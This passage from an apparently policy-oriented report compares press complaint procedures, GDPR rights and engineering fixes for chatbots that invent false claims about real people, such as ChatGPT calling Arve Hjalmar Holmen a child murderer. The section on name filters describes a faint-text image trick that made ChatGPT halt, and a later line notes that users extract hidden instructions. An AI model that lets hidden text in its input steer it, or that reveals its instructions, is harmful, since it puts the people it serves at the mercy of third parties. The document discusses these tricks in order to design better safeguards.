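| Year | Complaints IPSO rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld |
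|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 |

IPSO itself gave a higher figure of 555 investigations for 2025. That includes 191 complaints it set aside because someone else's complaint about the same article was the "lead" one, a category it had not counted in earlier years. IPSO also reported a favourable outcome for complainants in 68% of investigations. According to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*, IPSO upheld 53 complaints, rejected 62 and recorded 193 as resolved between the parties, while complainants dropped another 56. Those add up to 364 complaints, of which the 246 upheld or resolved make up 68%, so the success rate leaves out the 191 that were set aside. Upheld and resolved complaints were less than 4% of all the complaints IPSO received.

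Neither percentage shows how many complaints deserved to succeed, because many people complain about opinions they dislike and one headline can bring in hundreds of messages. Complainants won 46% of the 115 cases that the committee decided in 2025. The Swiss press council's results were similar. Schweizer Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) records 178 new complaints, with 20 upheld at least in part and 25 dismissed. In both countries, most cases end before a ruling, but complainants whose cases get that far have a nearly even chance of winning.

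The German council received 2,215 complaints in 2024. It rejected 507 at a preliminary check, sent 559 to its committees and issued 86 reprimands, according to Deutscher Presserat's *2024 neuer Höchststand an Rügen*. Reprimands reached a new record in 2025. At their March, June and September 2026 sittings, the committees dealt with 434 complaints and issued 52 reprimands.

In 2025, IPSO took an average of 12 days to deal with a complaint that raised no possible breach and 81 days to deal with one that did. A committee decision takes three to six months, according to IPSO's *Complaints FAQs*.

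Such delays would do more harm with a chatbot. A newspaper story gets most of its readers in the first days, so it is no longer spreading much by the time of a ruling in the third month. A model keeps producing the falsehood at the same rate. In the earlier example of the television presenter accused of tax fraud, the model gave 1,500 false answers a month, so a delay of 81 days would mean about 4,000 false answers.

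### Whether newspapers correct their errors

Complaint statistics leave out errors that nobody complains about, which are probably the great majority. For *Tip of the Iceberg* (2007), the American journalism researcher Scott Maier sent stories from ten daily newspapers to their sources. The sources found factual errors in 1,220 stories, of which the newspapers had corrected 23. Some of the errors were small, and sources can be wrong too, but the correction rate is very low even after a generous allowance for both.

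Dagoula and her co-authors looked at the corrections that did appear, in the 2016 print editions of four British newspapers.

| Newspaper | Corrections | Of these, linked to an IPSO ruling or settlement | More than 28 days after the story | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | 78 | 5 | 28% | 260 days |
| The Sun | 33 | 6 | 50% | 300 days |
| Daily Telegraph | 36 | 3 | 25% | 353 days |
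| The Times | 294 | 2 | about 5% | 984 days |

The Times printed far more corrections than the others, which probably has more to do with its willingness to correct than with its accuracy. It printed most of them within a week, but usually further back in the paper than the original story. The other three normally printed corrections on page 2, which was ahead of the original story in more than 80% of cases, though not when the error had been on the front page. Between a fifth and a half of the corrections included an apology.

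Corrections about people's reputations were often the slowest. The Sun took 172 days to withdraw a false story that the hypnotist Paul McKenna had been drunk and abusive on a flight. In June 2016 The Sun and the Daily Mail both linked Robert Murat, whom police had cleared of any part in Madeleine McCann's disappearance, to a man he had never met. The Mail had taken the claim from another newspaper. The Sun apologised in October and the Mail in December. If several chatbots made the same false accusation against someone, that person would also have to pursue each company separately.

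In Germany, Mey (2026) complains in *„Digitale Leichen“* that corrections appear where few people see them. The paper describes a Bild.de report that thousands of demonstrators in Berlin had called for the bombing of Israel. The crowd had been chanting that Israel was bombing and Germany was paying for it. Bild later conceded that a few dozen people at most had shouted the words in its headline. Mey blames the press council's own rules for how few people hear about online reprimands. A notice on an old article reaches only people who open it, and there may be very few of them by the time the council rules.

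### The charge of weakness

Critics say that industry bodies are too close to the companies they judge. IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, and the Press Recognition Panel describes it as a de facto trade body. In *Untrusted and unaccountable*, written for the campaign group Hacked Off, Sparkes and Chivers (2026) add that almost a thousand complainants gave up in 2025, and blame months of correspondence in which an unpaid member of the public faces a publisher's lawyers. They also distrust mediation, because an exhausted complainant may accept a token offer and IPSO then makes no finding about the breach.

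IPSO replies that most of the complaints it investigates end well for the public, and that readers are better off with regulated, accountable news than with unregulated content. It can also point to results without fines. The Jewish Chronicle removed a freelance journalist's articles on the war in Gaza and apologised after concerns about them, and IPSO worked with the paper for months without opening a formal investigation. Moritz Döbler, spokesman for the German press council, answered the charge that it is a "toothless tiger" in *Presserat-Sprecher Döbler*, an interview for the council's 70th anniversary. He said publishers take reprimands very seriously and the state should not police ethical conduct.

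IPSO's reply has some merit. The Telegraph had no fixed place for corrections until IPSO existed, and 425 of the 441 corrections in Dagoula's sample appeared without an IPSO ruling or settlement. Much of a regulator's benefit may come from making newspapers set up a routine for corrections, but a routine mostly catches errors that are easy to admit. The critics' case is strongest on serious allegations, where the newspaper has the most to lose and the delays were longest.

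An AI provider that judges complaints about its own product is even less independent than IPSO, which is at least formally separate from the newspapers it regulates.

### Wikipedia removes first

Unlike press regulators, Wikipedia requires removal before any discussion. Under its policy on biographies of living persons, editors must immediately remove contentious material about a living person if it has no source or a poor one. Anyone who wants to restore the material must show that it is properly sourced. The policy covers every page, and editors who remove such material are exempt from the usual limit on repeatedly undoing other people's changes. Wikipedia adopted the policy after the journalist John Seigenthaler found in 2005 that his biography had for months linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy.

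Under the policy, an allegation against a public figure belongs in the article if several reliable publications have documented it, even if that person objects. If someone who is not a public figure is accused of a crime, editors must seriously consider leaving out the accusation unless a court has convicted that person.

Wikipedia's approach suits language models better than the press procedure does. IPSO can assume that a reporter had some basis for a story, but a model's fabrication has none, and a brief search will often show that. A provider that wrongly blocks a claim can also easily lift the block. But providers lack Wikipedia's protection against abuse. Every removal on Wikipedia leaves a public trace in the page's history, and any reader can challenge it, whereas nobody outside the company can tell when a chatbot stops mentioning something.

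### A procedure for a provider

A provider could combine Wikipedia's speed with the written reasons of a press ruling.

| Step | What the provider does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Issues a case number, saves the chat and any cited pages, and checks identity where needed | 2 working days |
| Temporary block | Stops the specific claim if it is serious and a search finds no reliable source | Same 2 days; lapses after 28 |
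| Decision | Measures the recurrence rate, looks for sources and sends written reasons | 28 days |
| Appeal | Sends the case to a reviewer outside the company | 28 days to ask, 28 to answer |
| Public log | Adds an anonymous entry, with the recurrence rate before and after any fix | 1 month after the decision |

*Identity.* A user who only wants to report an error shouldn't have to prove anything. Identity checks matter when someone asks the provider to block a statement about a person, because the request may come from an impostor or an innocent namesake. For example, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who did go to prison, might ask Bing's provider to block statements that he did. An e-mail from a work address will often be enough, and the provider should ask for a passport copy only as a last resort. The provider also needs facts that distinguish the complainant from others of the same name, such as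 an occupation, a town or a year of birth.

*Evidence.* The complainant should supply the false answer and explain what is wrong with it. The provider should then have to find support for the statement, since few people can document that they have never harassed a student. The officer should search for sources and run the tests described in the previous section.

IPSO's remedies begin only once it has upheld a complaint, which is too late for a chatbot because it can repeat the claim in the meantime. The provider should therefore temporarily block the claim while it reviews the complaint, if the claim is an accusation that could endanger someone or make them lose their job, such as one of crime, abuse or professional fraud. The block should not cover the person's name, as Microsoft's filter did for the journalist Martin Bernklau. A provider that can't yet block a claim without blocking the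 name should ask the complainant whether they would prefer to have both blocked or neither.

The decision letter should state the exact claim the provider tested, how many questions it asked, how many answers contained the claim, which sources it found and what it will change. People whose complaints fail need these details as much as those who succeed, so they can see what evidence was missing. An officer who upholds a complaint should also say which of the routes described earlier produced the error and, if the model was repeating a false web page, identify the page.

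IPSO's reviewer can look only at the procedure, but whoever hears appeals against an AI provider's decisions should also be able to look at the facts, because the provider built the model, ran the tests and made the first decision. A newspaper or author whose accurate report the provider has blocked should also be able to appeal. Otherwise, only the person who wants the information removed would have a say.

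IPSO normally names the complainant in its published rulings, though it can agree not to. A provider's complaints log should leave names out by default, because a chatbot can misread a published denial, as Bing did with Turley's. The log should also count rejected and abandoned complaints, because a figure such as IPSO's 68% depends heavily on which cases are included.

Some complaints will be abusive. IPSO may reject complaints that are vexatious or disproportionate, considering both their substance and how people pursue them. Under Schweizer Presserat's *Geschäftsreglement* (2025), the Swiss council sends back submissions that are querulous, plainly unobjective or indecent. A provider will need a similar rule, especially now that people can use chatbots to write many plausible complaints quickly. But persistence alone is a poor sign of abuse, since someone has good reason to keep writing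 if a model keeps repeating an accusation against them. A safer rule is to close repeat complaints about the same statement unless they include new evidence or a new false answer. When many messages concern one statement, provider staff can merge them into a lead case, as IPSO does, provided they tell everyone who complained the outcome.

### What the providers' forms offer

The main providers' forms have covered only the first steps of this procedure. Nearly every chatbot has a thumbs-down button for sending feedback, but the provider doesn't open a case or promise an answer in response. Apart from that button, people have mostly had to choose between a privacy request and a legal complaint.

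In 2025, OpenAI's privacy policy let people request a correction if ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about them. OpenAI warned that it might be unable to correct every error, and offered to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's answers instead. The removal form asked for the person's name and country, whether they were a public figure, and the prompts that had produced the answer, with screenshots. OpenAI said on the form that it would weigh privacy against the public's access to information. In its policy from the same period, Anthropic also promised a reasonable effort to correct inaccurate personal data in Claude's answers, but warned that this might not be feasible. Google let users report a Gemini answer for legal reasons, which better suits people who can name the law that the answer breaks.

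None of these forms offered a temporary block within a fixed time, an appeal to someone outside the company or a public log of decisions. The privacy route also treats the problem as one of personal data, which excludes a company that a chatbot falsely calls insolvent. But since 19 June 2026, as the law firm Bates Wells explains, data protection law has required organisations in Britain to provide a way to complain about their handling of personal data. *ICO Complaint Handling Guidance* gives them 30 days to acknowledge each complaint, so a damaging falsehood could stay up that long before anyone replies.

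### Three test cases

Jeffery Battle, the aerospace lecturer, complains that Bing wrongly says he went to prison for eighteen years. An officer who searches for "Battle" and "eighteen years" will find reliable reports of a real conviction, and a careless officer would reject the complaint without checking who the reports are about. The procedure works only if the officer makes that check. The lecturer's career and middle name would show that the convicted man is someone else. The officer should then block the link between the two men the same day and leave both biographies available. The final decision should record the error as a conflation, so that engineers work on telling namesakes apart and don't try to delete a real conviction. Hood's case would be simpler, because a court judgment had already praised his conduct.

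The German Press Council distinguishes between headlines that adopt a disputed accusation and headlines that attribute it to a source. It reprimanded Bild.de over a headline that adopted the accusation that Anas Al-Sharif, an Al Jazeera reporter killed by Israel in Gaza, was a terrorist. It cleared a newspaper whose headline attributed to the Israeli army the claim that Hamas had paid him (Deutscher Presserat, *Presserat entscheidet über Massenbeschwerde*). Suppose a national newspaper reports that three former patients accuse a surgeon of operating without their consent. The surgeon denies it, and no court or medical board has ruled. By that standard, a chatbot may say that three patients have accused the surgeon and that the surgeon denies it, but it may not state as fact that the surgeon operated without consent.

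The provider should therefore leave the allegation in place and test how often the model omits the words "accuse" and "denies". If 40 of 200 answers present the accusation as fact, the surgeon has a valid complaint about those 40. It is harder to decide whether the model should mention the accusation when someone only asks for the surgeon's opening hours. Editors following Wikipedia's policy would probably leave out an accusation against a private individual if it had only one newspaper source, and a provider could reasonably do the same unless the user asks about complaints.

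**A politician and a true report.** Six weeks before an election, a member of parliament tells the provider that its chatbot is spreading a lie that they were fined for false expense claims. The officer confirms the complainant's identity but finds the tribunal's decision and reports in two newspapers. The officer therefore imposes no temporary block and rejects the complaint with links to those sources. If the politician's staff send the same complaint thirty more times, the officer can close each one by referring to the first. The log records, without naming the politician, that an elected official asked for the removal of a documented report.

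If the newspaper reports are behind a paywall and the tribunal has moved its archive, the officer may not find the reports or the tribunal's records within two working days, and a 28-day block would cover most of the campaign. For candidates and office-holders, a second officer should approve any block, and the provider should review it every few days until polling day.

However, a complaint should not fail just because a politician made it. In 2025 IPSO upheld accuracy complaints from Richard Tice, deputy leader of Reform UK, about reports on a steel plant's closure, and another from the former minister Gavin Williamson. The member of parliament in this example might be right about a detail. If the fine was £500 and the chatbot keeps giving it as £50,000, the officer should have the amount corrected and leave the rest of the report alone.

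## Demanding rectification or erasure under data protection law

A provider can change or withdraw its complaints form at any time, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people in Europe legal rights against false statements about them. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply it too, and Britain has kept its own version. Binns and Edwards say that more than 120 other jurisdictions have data protection laws.

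### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be damaging or private, so a wrong birthday counts as well as an invented conviction. The person must be alive, so a dead person's family has no claim unless national law gives them one. Companies have no rights under the GDPR either, although a company's owner might have a claim if the AI's answer also contains something false about the owner.

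The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a chatbot, this is normally the provider. Article 5 requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained. People can demand rectification under Article 16 or erasure under Article 17. Article 16 also lets them have incomplete data completed, which would help someone like Brian Hood if a chatbot mentioned his involvement in the bribery affair but left out that he had reported it.

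A controller has one month to respond. It can take two more if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and explain that the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Article 18 entitles the person to have the use of a disputed fact restricted while the controller checks it. This is the closest legal equivalent to the temporary block suggested earlier for serious accusations, though the article doesn't set a deadline for imposing the restriction.

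Article 19 requires a controller that corrects or erases data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. For a chatbot, the recipients would presumably include the users who saw the false answer. A provider that keeps chat logs could find many of them, but it could argue that searching millions of private conversations is disproportionate and would intrude on people's privacy.

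The right to erasure does not apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information, so a politician can't use it to remove an accurate report of a fine. Article 85 also requires member states to make exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work. The right to rectification in Article 16 has no free-expression exception, and it is hard to see why the public would need false information. A provider might claim a national exemption for journalism, but that would be hard to argue for answers that no editor has read.

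### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The first of these complaints concerned a date of birth, which a model often has to guess. In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna privacy group co-founded by the campaigner Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth, and noyb accused OpenAI of refusing to correct or delete it, according to Nordot. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but could not correct the date or block it without blocking everything else about the person. Dawn (2025) also reports noyb's claim that OpenAI cannot correct the wrong answers ChatGPT invents.

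In 2023, after discovering that ChatGPT's answers to users described him as dead, the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data. OpenAI responded with what he took to be a filter on his name. He considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and all the training data that mentioned him. Binns and Edwards report that OpenAI does not seem to have done so, which they find unsurprising.

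noyb's second complaint is about a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim, has never held public office, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It added that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Holmen does have three sons, and ChatGPT also got his home town right. He told the BBC that it was roughly right about the age gap between the boys.

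In its complaint to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, noyb (2025) asked that OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune its model, which means training it further, until it produces accurate results about Holmen. noyb also asked that OpenAI limit its use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. In one of the complaint's headings, noyb asked that OpenAI notify everyone who received the output, but it didn't explain how in the paragraph beneath.

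The demand for accurate results is a little odd for a private person. Holmen presumably doesn't want ChatGPT to have more information about his family, and the best answer to a stranger who asks about him would be that it has no information about him.

Holmen first complained to OpenAI directly and received a template reply. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's public response that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models. ChatGPT had also gained web search, and noyb accepts that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. But noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system. One could test this by asking ChatGPT about him repeatedly with web search off.

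Neither complaint has led to a ruling. When a company operates across Europe, the GDPR generally gives the lead to the authority in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary the controller for European users from 15 February 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by complaining only about the American company. It argued that the Dublin office, which had 22 staff listed on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer roles, had no real power to make decisions about the model.

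That attempt failed, and by 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had taken the lead. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. Its list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, also showed the Austrian complaint as pending after two years and five months. The GDPR gives a provider at most three months to answer a request but sets no deadline for a regulator's final decision.

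Another complaint about OpenAI, lodged with the Dutch authority in October 2023, took six months to reach Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC (2025) recorded the outcome in May 2025 under the rules for amicable settlements, which close one person's case without setting a precedent. The number of people contacting the DPC rose by 45% in 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026), largely because complainants now use language models to write their complaints.

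Italy's regulator acted sooner, briefly banning ChatGPT in April 2023, partly because of inaccurate personal data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority has published a final decision on possible breaches during ChatGPT's launch period. A joint task force of regulators issued only preliminary views in May 2024. Binns and Edwards call its suggestions timid because they amounted to telling users how the model generates text and that it may be wrong.

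### Whether the weights contain personal data

Regulators will have to decide what a provider must correct. If personal data exists only in a chatbot's answers, OpenAI may have done enough once ChatGPT stops calling Holmen a murderer. If the model's weights also contain personal data, people may be able to demand a change to the model itself.

The best-known case for the narrower view comes from Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a model stores no personal data. A model processes text as tokens, which are usually fragments of words. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel" and "ogen", and the same "gel" can also begin "gelb", the word for yellow. Training records how these fragments relate to one another. The authority argues that "ller"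 often follows "Mü" because of how German is written, and that this pattern gives no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

HmbBfDI contrasts these fragments with vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or their property. Researchers have extracted personal details from models, but HmbBfDI doubts that this changes the legal position. Such attacks take a lot of skill and money and may be illegal, and only means of identification that are lawful and don't require disproportionate effort count under the law.

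Binns and Edwards reject nearly every step of this argument. GPT-4 treats "Müller" as a single token, but the model represents it differently depending on the surrounding words, such as whether "Thomas" or "Gerd" comes before it (both Müllers are famous footballers). Text converted to numbers can still be personal data, because every computer file consists of numbers, and an encrypted file is still personal data for anyone who has the key. The phrase "2008 US Presidential Election winner" is often followed by "Obama", and this pattern in language is also information about a man. The GDPR covers all processing of personal data, not just storage.

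Getting personal data out of a model does not always require an attack. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, points out that a simple "Who is…" question can be enough. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, report that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise examples that appear more often in the training text.

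The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, also rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data from the training text can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training text, and an insignificant risk that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must judge this case by case from the developer's documentation. The EDPB adds that a model designed to answer questions about specific people with data from its training can never be anonymous. A general chatbot that readily answers "Who is Brian Hood?" would probably have trouble passing the insignificant-risk test.

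The opinion is less useful to someone the model has learned nothing about. The EDPB recognises that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate, but its test concerns people whose data was used in training. The test fits Hood, because ChatGPT distorted his role in a real affair. An invented murder was never in the training text, so there may be no stored record of it to erase.

Binns and Edwards concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence. If the training text mentions no Mia Müller and the model generates "Mia Müller has lied" from text about other Mias and other Müllers, they would accept that the statement is not personal data, even though real women have that name. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears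 fictional or factual. Holmen has a strong case on that test, because the answer about him gave his full name, his town and a prison sentence, and read like a news report. Pesch goes further and argues that false facts about a real person breach the accuracy rule even if the training data never mentioned that person.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that the prompt is what allows a person to be identified, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether users of a particular product are reasonably likely to enter such a prompt. The same model might then contain personal data when it runs a public chatbot but not when it runs a company's translation tool.

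| Position | Where the personal data is | What this implies for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI in 2024 | Only in prompts and answers | Each company that runs the model must correct or block its own answers |
| VISCHER | In the model, if users of that product are likely to draw it out | It varies from product to product |
| EDPB | In the model, unless the developer shows that both risks are insignificant | Regulators can choose any proportionate measure |
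| Pesch; Binns and Edwards | In the model, at least for public chatbots | A change to the model in principle, or a lesser measure where that is proportionate |

Hamburg may no longer hold its original view. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority expressly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice for Facebook and Instagram users, doesn't mention a change of view, but it warns that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that its influence cannot be removed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that training removes references to individuals.

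The two sides agree more on remedies than on theory. Germany's federal regulator received 30 usable responses to a consultation in 2025, more than half of them from business. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, report that a sixth of respondents considered models always anonymous, a sixth considered them never anonymous, and the rest thought it depended on the risk in each case. To honour requests for access, correction or erasure, 76% favoured measures around the model, such as output filters, and only 4% thought unlearning was usable. Even Pesch accepts that a filter may be adequate in some cases, because removing one person's data from a model can make other people's data easier to extract.

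The dispute matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights for others to download. Under Hamburg's 2024 view, the downloaded file contains no personal data, so someone in Holmen's position would have to ask every company that runs the model to fix its answers. If the weights contain personal data, there is a stronger case for making the developer correct the model before distributing it further.

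Lawmakers may settle some of this before the courts do. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, has proposed legislation on personal data that models have memorised. Companies are also lobbying, and the industry association Bitkom (2025) argues that models are not databases. *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* (noyb, 2026) describes a leaked proposal that, by noyb's account, would put AI companies' profits ahead of people's fundamental rights.

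### Why these rights may work better than libel law

Binns and Edwards argue that data protection law is better suited than libel law to false statements by chatbots, mainly because people like Binns care more about future answers than about damages. Libel law focuses on compensating people for harm already done, whereas rectification and erasure apply to the data itself.

A libel claim is also uncertain and expensive. It isn't clear that a provider counts as a publisher. In 2009 an English judge held that Google did not publish the automatically generated snippets in its search results, but later courts have been less willing to excuse companies because a process is automated. In England, the claimant must also show serious harm, so the claim could fail if nobody believed the chatbot. Most of the big Western providers are in the United States, where libel claims are harder to win.

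Under data protection law, by contrast, Binns would need to prove only that the quotation was inaccurate personal data, not that it had damaged his reputation. A regulator could enforce the law at no cost to him. Binns and Edwards see this as particularly important for ordinary people, whom newspapers seldom write about but whom a chatbot can discuss with anyone who enters their name. However, they say that regulators enforce the law "at least in theory", and Holmen's 20-month wait supports that qualification. People can also enforce their rights in court, but then they face the cost of litigation.

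Binns and Edwards concede that the technical remedies have considerable limits. Filters are brittle, and a filter on a name blocks too much while missing other ways of referring to the same person. Model editing and unlearning were still immature when they wrote. If providers can't satisfy every request without badly damaging their models, Binns and Edwards suggest a proportionality test that weighs how serious the falsehood is and how much harm it does. An invented murder might justify expensive work on the model, while a wrong birthday might not. The test should also weigh the harm done by crude remedies, since removing a public figure from ChatGPT altogether to suppress one wrong date would be disproportionate.

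Individual rights also do little to help people who never learn what a chatbot has told others about them, or to make information more reliable in general. Binns and Edwards therefore propose a separate public duty on providers to take reasonable care that their models don't spread invented material. They admit that this could conflict with individual rights, since constantly retraining models to satisfy individual requests would use a lot of energy.

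### Delisting from search engines

Search engines have already handled a very large number of these requests. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* that a search engine is a controller of the personal data in its results. People can therefore ask it to stop showing certain links when someone searches for their name. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it.

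Binns and Edwards cite around 3 million requests to Google in the first five years. Google's published counts suggest this is the number of web addresses people asked it to remove, in fewer than a million requests. That is about 50,000 addresses a month, and Google removed a little under half of them.

Google decides on the request first. It weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page, and considers whether the person has a role in public life. If Google refuses, the person can go to a data protection authority or a court.

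In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on search links to false information in *TU and RE v Google*. A person who wants a link removed must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, using the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, but they don't need a court judgment against the website first. The search engine's operator doesn't have to investigate the facts. If it knows that legal proceedings about the accuracy of a page are under way, it must add a warning to its results.

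These rules would transfer only partly to chatbots. It is reasonable to spare a search engine from investigating an article that somebody else wrote, but a provider should have to investigate more when its own model has generated a false claim that someone was convicted. The duty to warn would suit chatbots well. While Holmen's case was pending, an answer about him could have included a note that he disputed the accusation, though blocking such a serious accusation would have been better.

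Delisting is also technically much easier. A search engine can suppress one address for one name without affecting anything else, and can restore it if the decision was wrong. Binns and Edwards estimate that unlearning would significantly degrade a model if requests ran into the hundreds of thousands. They assume that unlearning a person is about as hard as unlearning a document, which nobody had established, and that a model lasts about three years. A new version of GPT-5.6 Sol came out after only a month, so a provider that repaired models one person at a time might have to check or repeat the repairs far more often.

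Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large search engine" and imposed stricter rules on it. The classification falls under the Digital Services Act, not the GDPR, so it doesn't in itself give anyone a right to delisting. But it may make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the rulings on search engines are irrelevant to ChatGPT.

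Critics object that delisting lets a private company decide first what the public may find, usually without publishing its reasons. The page's publisher isn't guaranteed a hearing before the link is removed. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require Google to delist links worldwide, so a search from New York may still show a link that Google has removed for users in Paris. If providers limited their corrections in the same way, ChatGPT could stop calling Holmen a murderer to users in Norway but still do so to an employer in Chicago.

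## Stopping the model from repeating the statement

Once a complaints officer or a regulator decides that a statement is false, the provider's engineers have to stop the model from repeating it. Their tools differ in speed and in how much they affect the model's other output. The times below are rough estimates for a provider that already has the necessary software.

| Fix | Time | What it misses | What it can damage |
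|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Minutes | Answers that describe the person without the name | Every answer about anyone with that name |
| Claim filter | Hours | Unusual wordings | Denials and fair reports of the same claim |
| Instruction to the model | Hours | Long chats, other products | Little, until there are many instructions |
| Removing a retrieved page | Hours, or weeks if the site's owner has to act | Errors in the weights | Access to anything true on the page |
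| Verified record | Days | Questions that don't lead to the record | Little, if the record is right |
| Model editing | Minutes of computing, days of testing | Other wordings, languages and implications | Similar names, and much more after many edits |
| Unlearning | Hours or days, usually in batches | Indirect questions | Related facts |
| Retraining | Months | Anything the new model guesses | Edits made to the old model |

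It makes sense to start near the top, because a filter can stop the harm today while engineers look for the cause.

### Blocking a name

The simplest output filter looks for a string of letters, such as a name, and stops any answer that contains it.

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" ended a chat with an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Other users found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, did too. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. Programmers who connected directly to OpenAI's models could use all these names, so the filter protected these people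 only from statements made in ChatGPT.

OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block about a week after the first reports. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters, the company said this was an internal tool for protecting privacy. OpenAI didn't explain the other names. Ars Technica dates the first block to April 2023, when OpenAI met a 28-day deadline that Hood had set, and infers that the other people had probably complained too. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called that inference speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter defended it in the comments. The blocked names don't match the lawsuits. Turley had not sued and said OpenAI had never contacted him, while ChatGPT still answered questions about Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

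Much of the harm was to people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Ars Technica points out that hundreds or thousands of people are probably called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. The block also let strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put the name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

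After OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT told a reporter at Entrepreneur that the name could refer to several people and asked which one the reporter meant. Such a question takes the user a few seconds to answer and makes the model less likely to attribute one man's record to another.

### Blocking a claim

A claim filter blocks a particular statement about a particular person. A quick search can first pick out draft answers that mention the person by name or description, and a second model can then check whether each of those drafts asserts the blocked claim. For Hood, the blocked claim might be "The Brian Hood who was mayor of Hepburn Shire committed a crime in the bribery affair".

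| Draft answer | Name filter | Claim filter |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood spent 30 months in prison | Stops it | Stops it |
| Brian Hood exposed the bribery | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Brian Hood was never in prison | Stops it | Lets it through, if it reads the whole sentence |
| A different Brian Hood runs a bakery | Stops it | Lets it through |
| The whistleblower, later a mayor, went to prison | Lets it through | Stops it, if the first stage also looks for descriptions |

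The second model adds some cost, but only to the small share of answers that mention someone on the list. Delay is a more noticeable problem because chatbots usually display an answer word by word. The provider must either hold the answer back until the check finishes or cut it off after the accusation has begun to appear.

Claim filters can also block acceptable statements and miss false ones. A crude filter that looks for "Hood" near "prison" will block Hood's own denial. The first stage can fail too, because software doesn't always recognise names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) collected about 12,000 human names that are easily mistaken for things other than people. A provider can find many of these errors before release by testing the filter on denials, namesakes and accurate news reports, as well as on the false statement.

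### Supplying the right facts

Most chatbots give the model hidden instructions before the user's first message. The provider could add a line to these such as "Brian Hood, the former mayor of Hepburn Shire, reported the Note Printing Australia bribery and was never charged". Stating the true fact is safer than writing "do not say that Hood went to prison", because users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its instructions and would then see the accusation.

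An instruction to the model takes minutes to write and an afternoon to test. It works best on errors that disappear when a tester rephrases the question. But the model has to process the instruction in every chat, including those about cooking or tax. A few such instructions do no harm, but ten thousand would be expensive and would probably interfere with one another. They also don't correct the error for companies that use the same model with their own instructions.

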